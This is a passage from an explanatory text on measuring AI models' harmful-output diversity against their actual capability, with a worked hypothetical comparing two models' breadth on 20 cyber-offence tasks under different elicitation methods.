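*HarmProfile* reports a correlation of 0.55 between diversity and capability, which is one argument for using diversity as evidence of capability. However, a correlation of that size accounts for only about 30% of the variation between models. Evaluators can also usually look up a model's general capability rating, which is a better guide than the diversity of its harmful texts.

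The direction of the correlation may also depend on the type of model. Springer and colleagues found that, in two model families, larger base models wrote more varied stories than smaller ones, but larger assistants generally wrote less varied ones. The *HarmProfile* correlation therefore supports only a rough prediction about similar models sampled in the same way.

A better argument for measuring diversity is that scoring a few hundred texts takes minutes, while the laboratory trial took eight weeks and 153 participants. An evaluator can use the scores to find outputs unlike the rest, read them, and add the tasks they describe to a list for proper testing. A sharp rise in diversity between two versions of a model is also a good reason to look more closely. But an evaluator shouldn't drop a task from testing just because it never appeared in the model's outputs.

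Diversity scores are also useful for comparing what models tend to write when elicited in the same way. A developer could use them to see whether safety training has made harmful outputs more repetitive. To claim that the training also reduced what the model can do, the developer would have to test it on tasks.

### A report that could support a claim of breadth

Suppose an evaluator wants to compare the breadth of two models, P and Q, in cyber offence. She chooses this domain because she can check success automatically on isolated practice systems. For fraud or biology, she would often need trials with people.

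Before testing, the evaluator lists 20 distinct tasks and defines success for each. Experts also rate each task's severity before testing, so the results can't influence the ratings. If she has to change a definition later, she should do it before she knows which model benefits, and report the change. Hong and colleagues lowered the success threshold for one task after their trial, but before they knew which group each result came from.

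She then collects 300 texts from each model without naming any of the tasks. Labelers who don't know which model wrote each text record the tasks it describes. This part of the study measures diversity and coverage.

She measures capability by having each model attempt every task 30 times: ten with a plain request, ten with a detailed description of the goal, and ten with software tools and the chance to correct mistakes. A task counts as completed if the automatic check confirms at least three successes in ten attempts with any one method. This rule mostly excludes lucky results, because a task with a true success rate of 5% under every method would pass only about 3% of the time. If people had to judge success, she would hide the model's identity from them, much as Hong and colleagues coded their samples and mixed the two groups.

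| Result | Model P | Model Q |
|---|---|---|
| Vendi score of 300 texts | 14 | 6 |
| Tasks described in those texts | 17 of 20 | 8 of 20 |
| Tasks completed, plain request only | 4 of 20 | 5 of 20 |
| Tasks completed, any method | 5 of 20 | 12 of 20 |
| 95% interval for the share completed | 11% to 47% | 39% to 78% |
| Low-severity tasks completed | 3 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| Medium-severity tasks completed | 1 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
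| High-severity tasks completed | 1 of 4 | 0 of 4 |

P has more than twice Q's Vendi score and describes about twice as many tasks, but Q completes more than twice as many as P. Q's texts were repetitive because it kept returning to a few subjects when nobody named a task. P wrote about nearly every task on the list but could rarely do what it described.

With the plain request alone, the models would have looked nearly equal, one completing four tasks and the other five. Most of Q's advantage appeared only when she used the other methods. Someone who used a single elicitation method could have reported, accurately but misleadingly, that the two models had similar capability.

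The two intervals overlap, but both models attempted the same tasks, so a task-by-task comparison is more informative. Both models completed four of the tasks, Q alone completed another eight, and P alone completed one. If neither model had an advantage, a split at least this uneven would occur about 4% of the time. This is reasonable evidence that Q's capability is broader.

The scope of that conclusion depends on how the evaluator chose the tasks. If she drew them at random from a longer list, the intervals apply to that whole list, but if she picked them by hand, she can report only what happened on these 20 tasks. She should also state whether the models' safeguards were on, because a model that can complete a task may refuse to do so in normal use.

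She still can't conclude that Q is more dangerous. All 12 tasks Q completed were of low or medium severity, while P completed one of high severity. A single count of completed tasks would hide this difference, and a developer might reasonably worry more about P. Q may also be able to complete the high-severity task that it failed. Even if Q failed all of 30 attempts, its true success rate could be as high as about 10%, so the evaluator should run more attempts on the high-severity tasks before treating them as beyond Q's ability.
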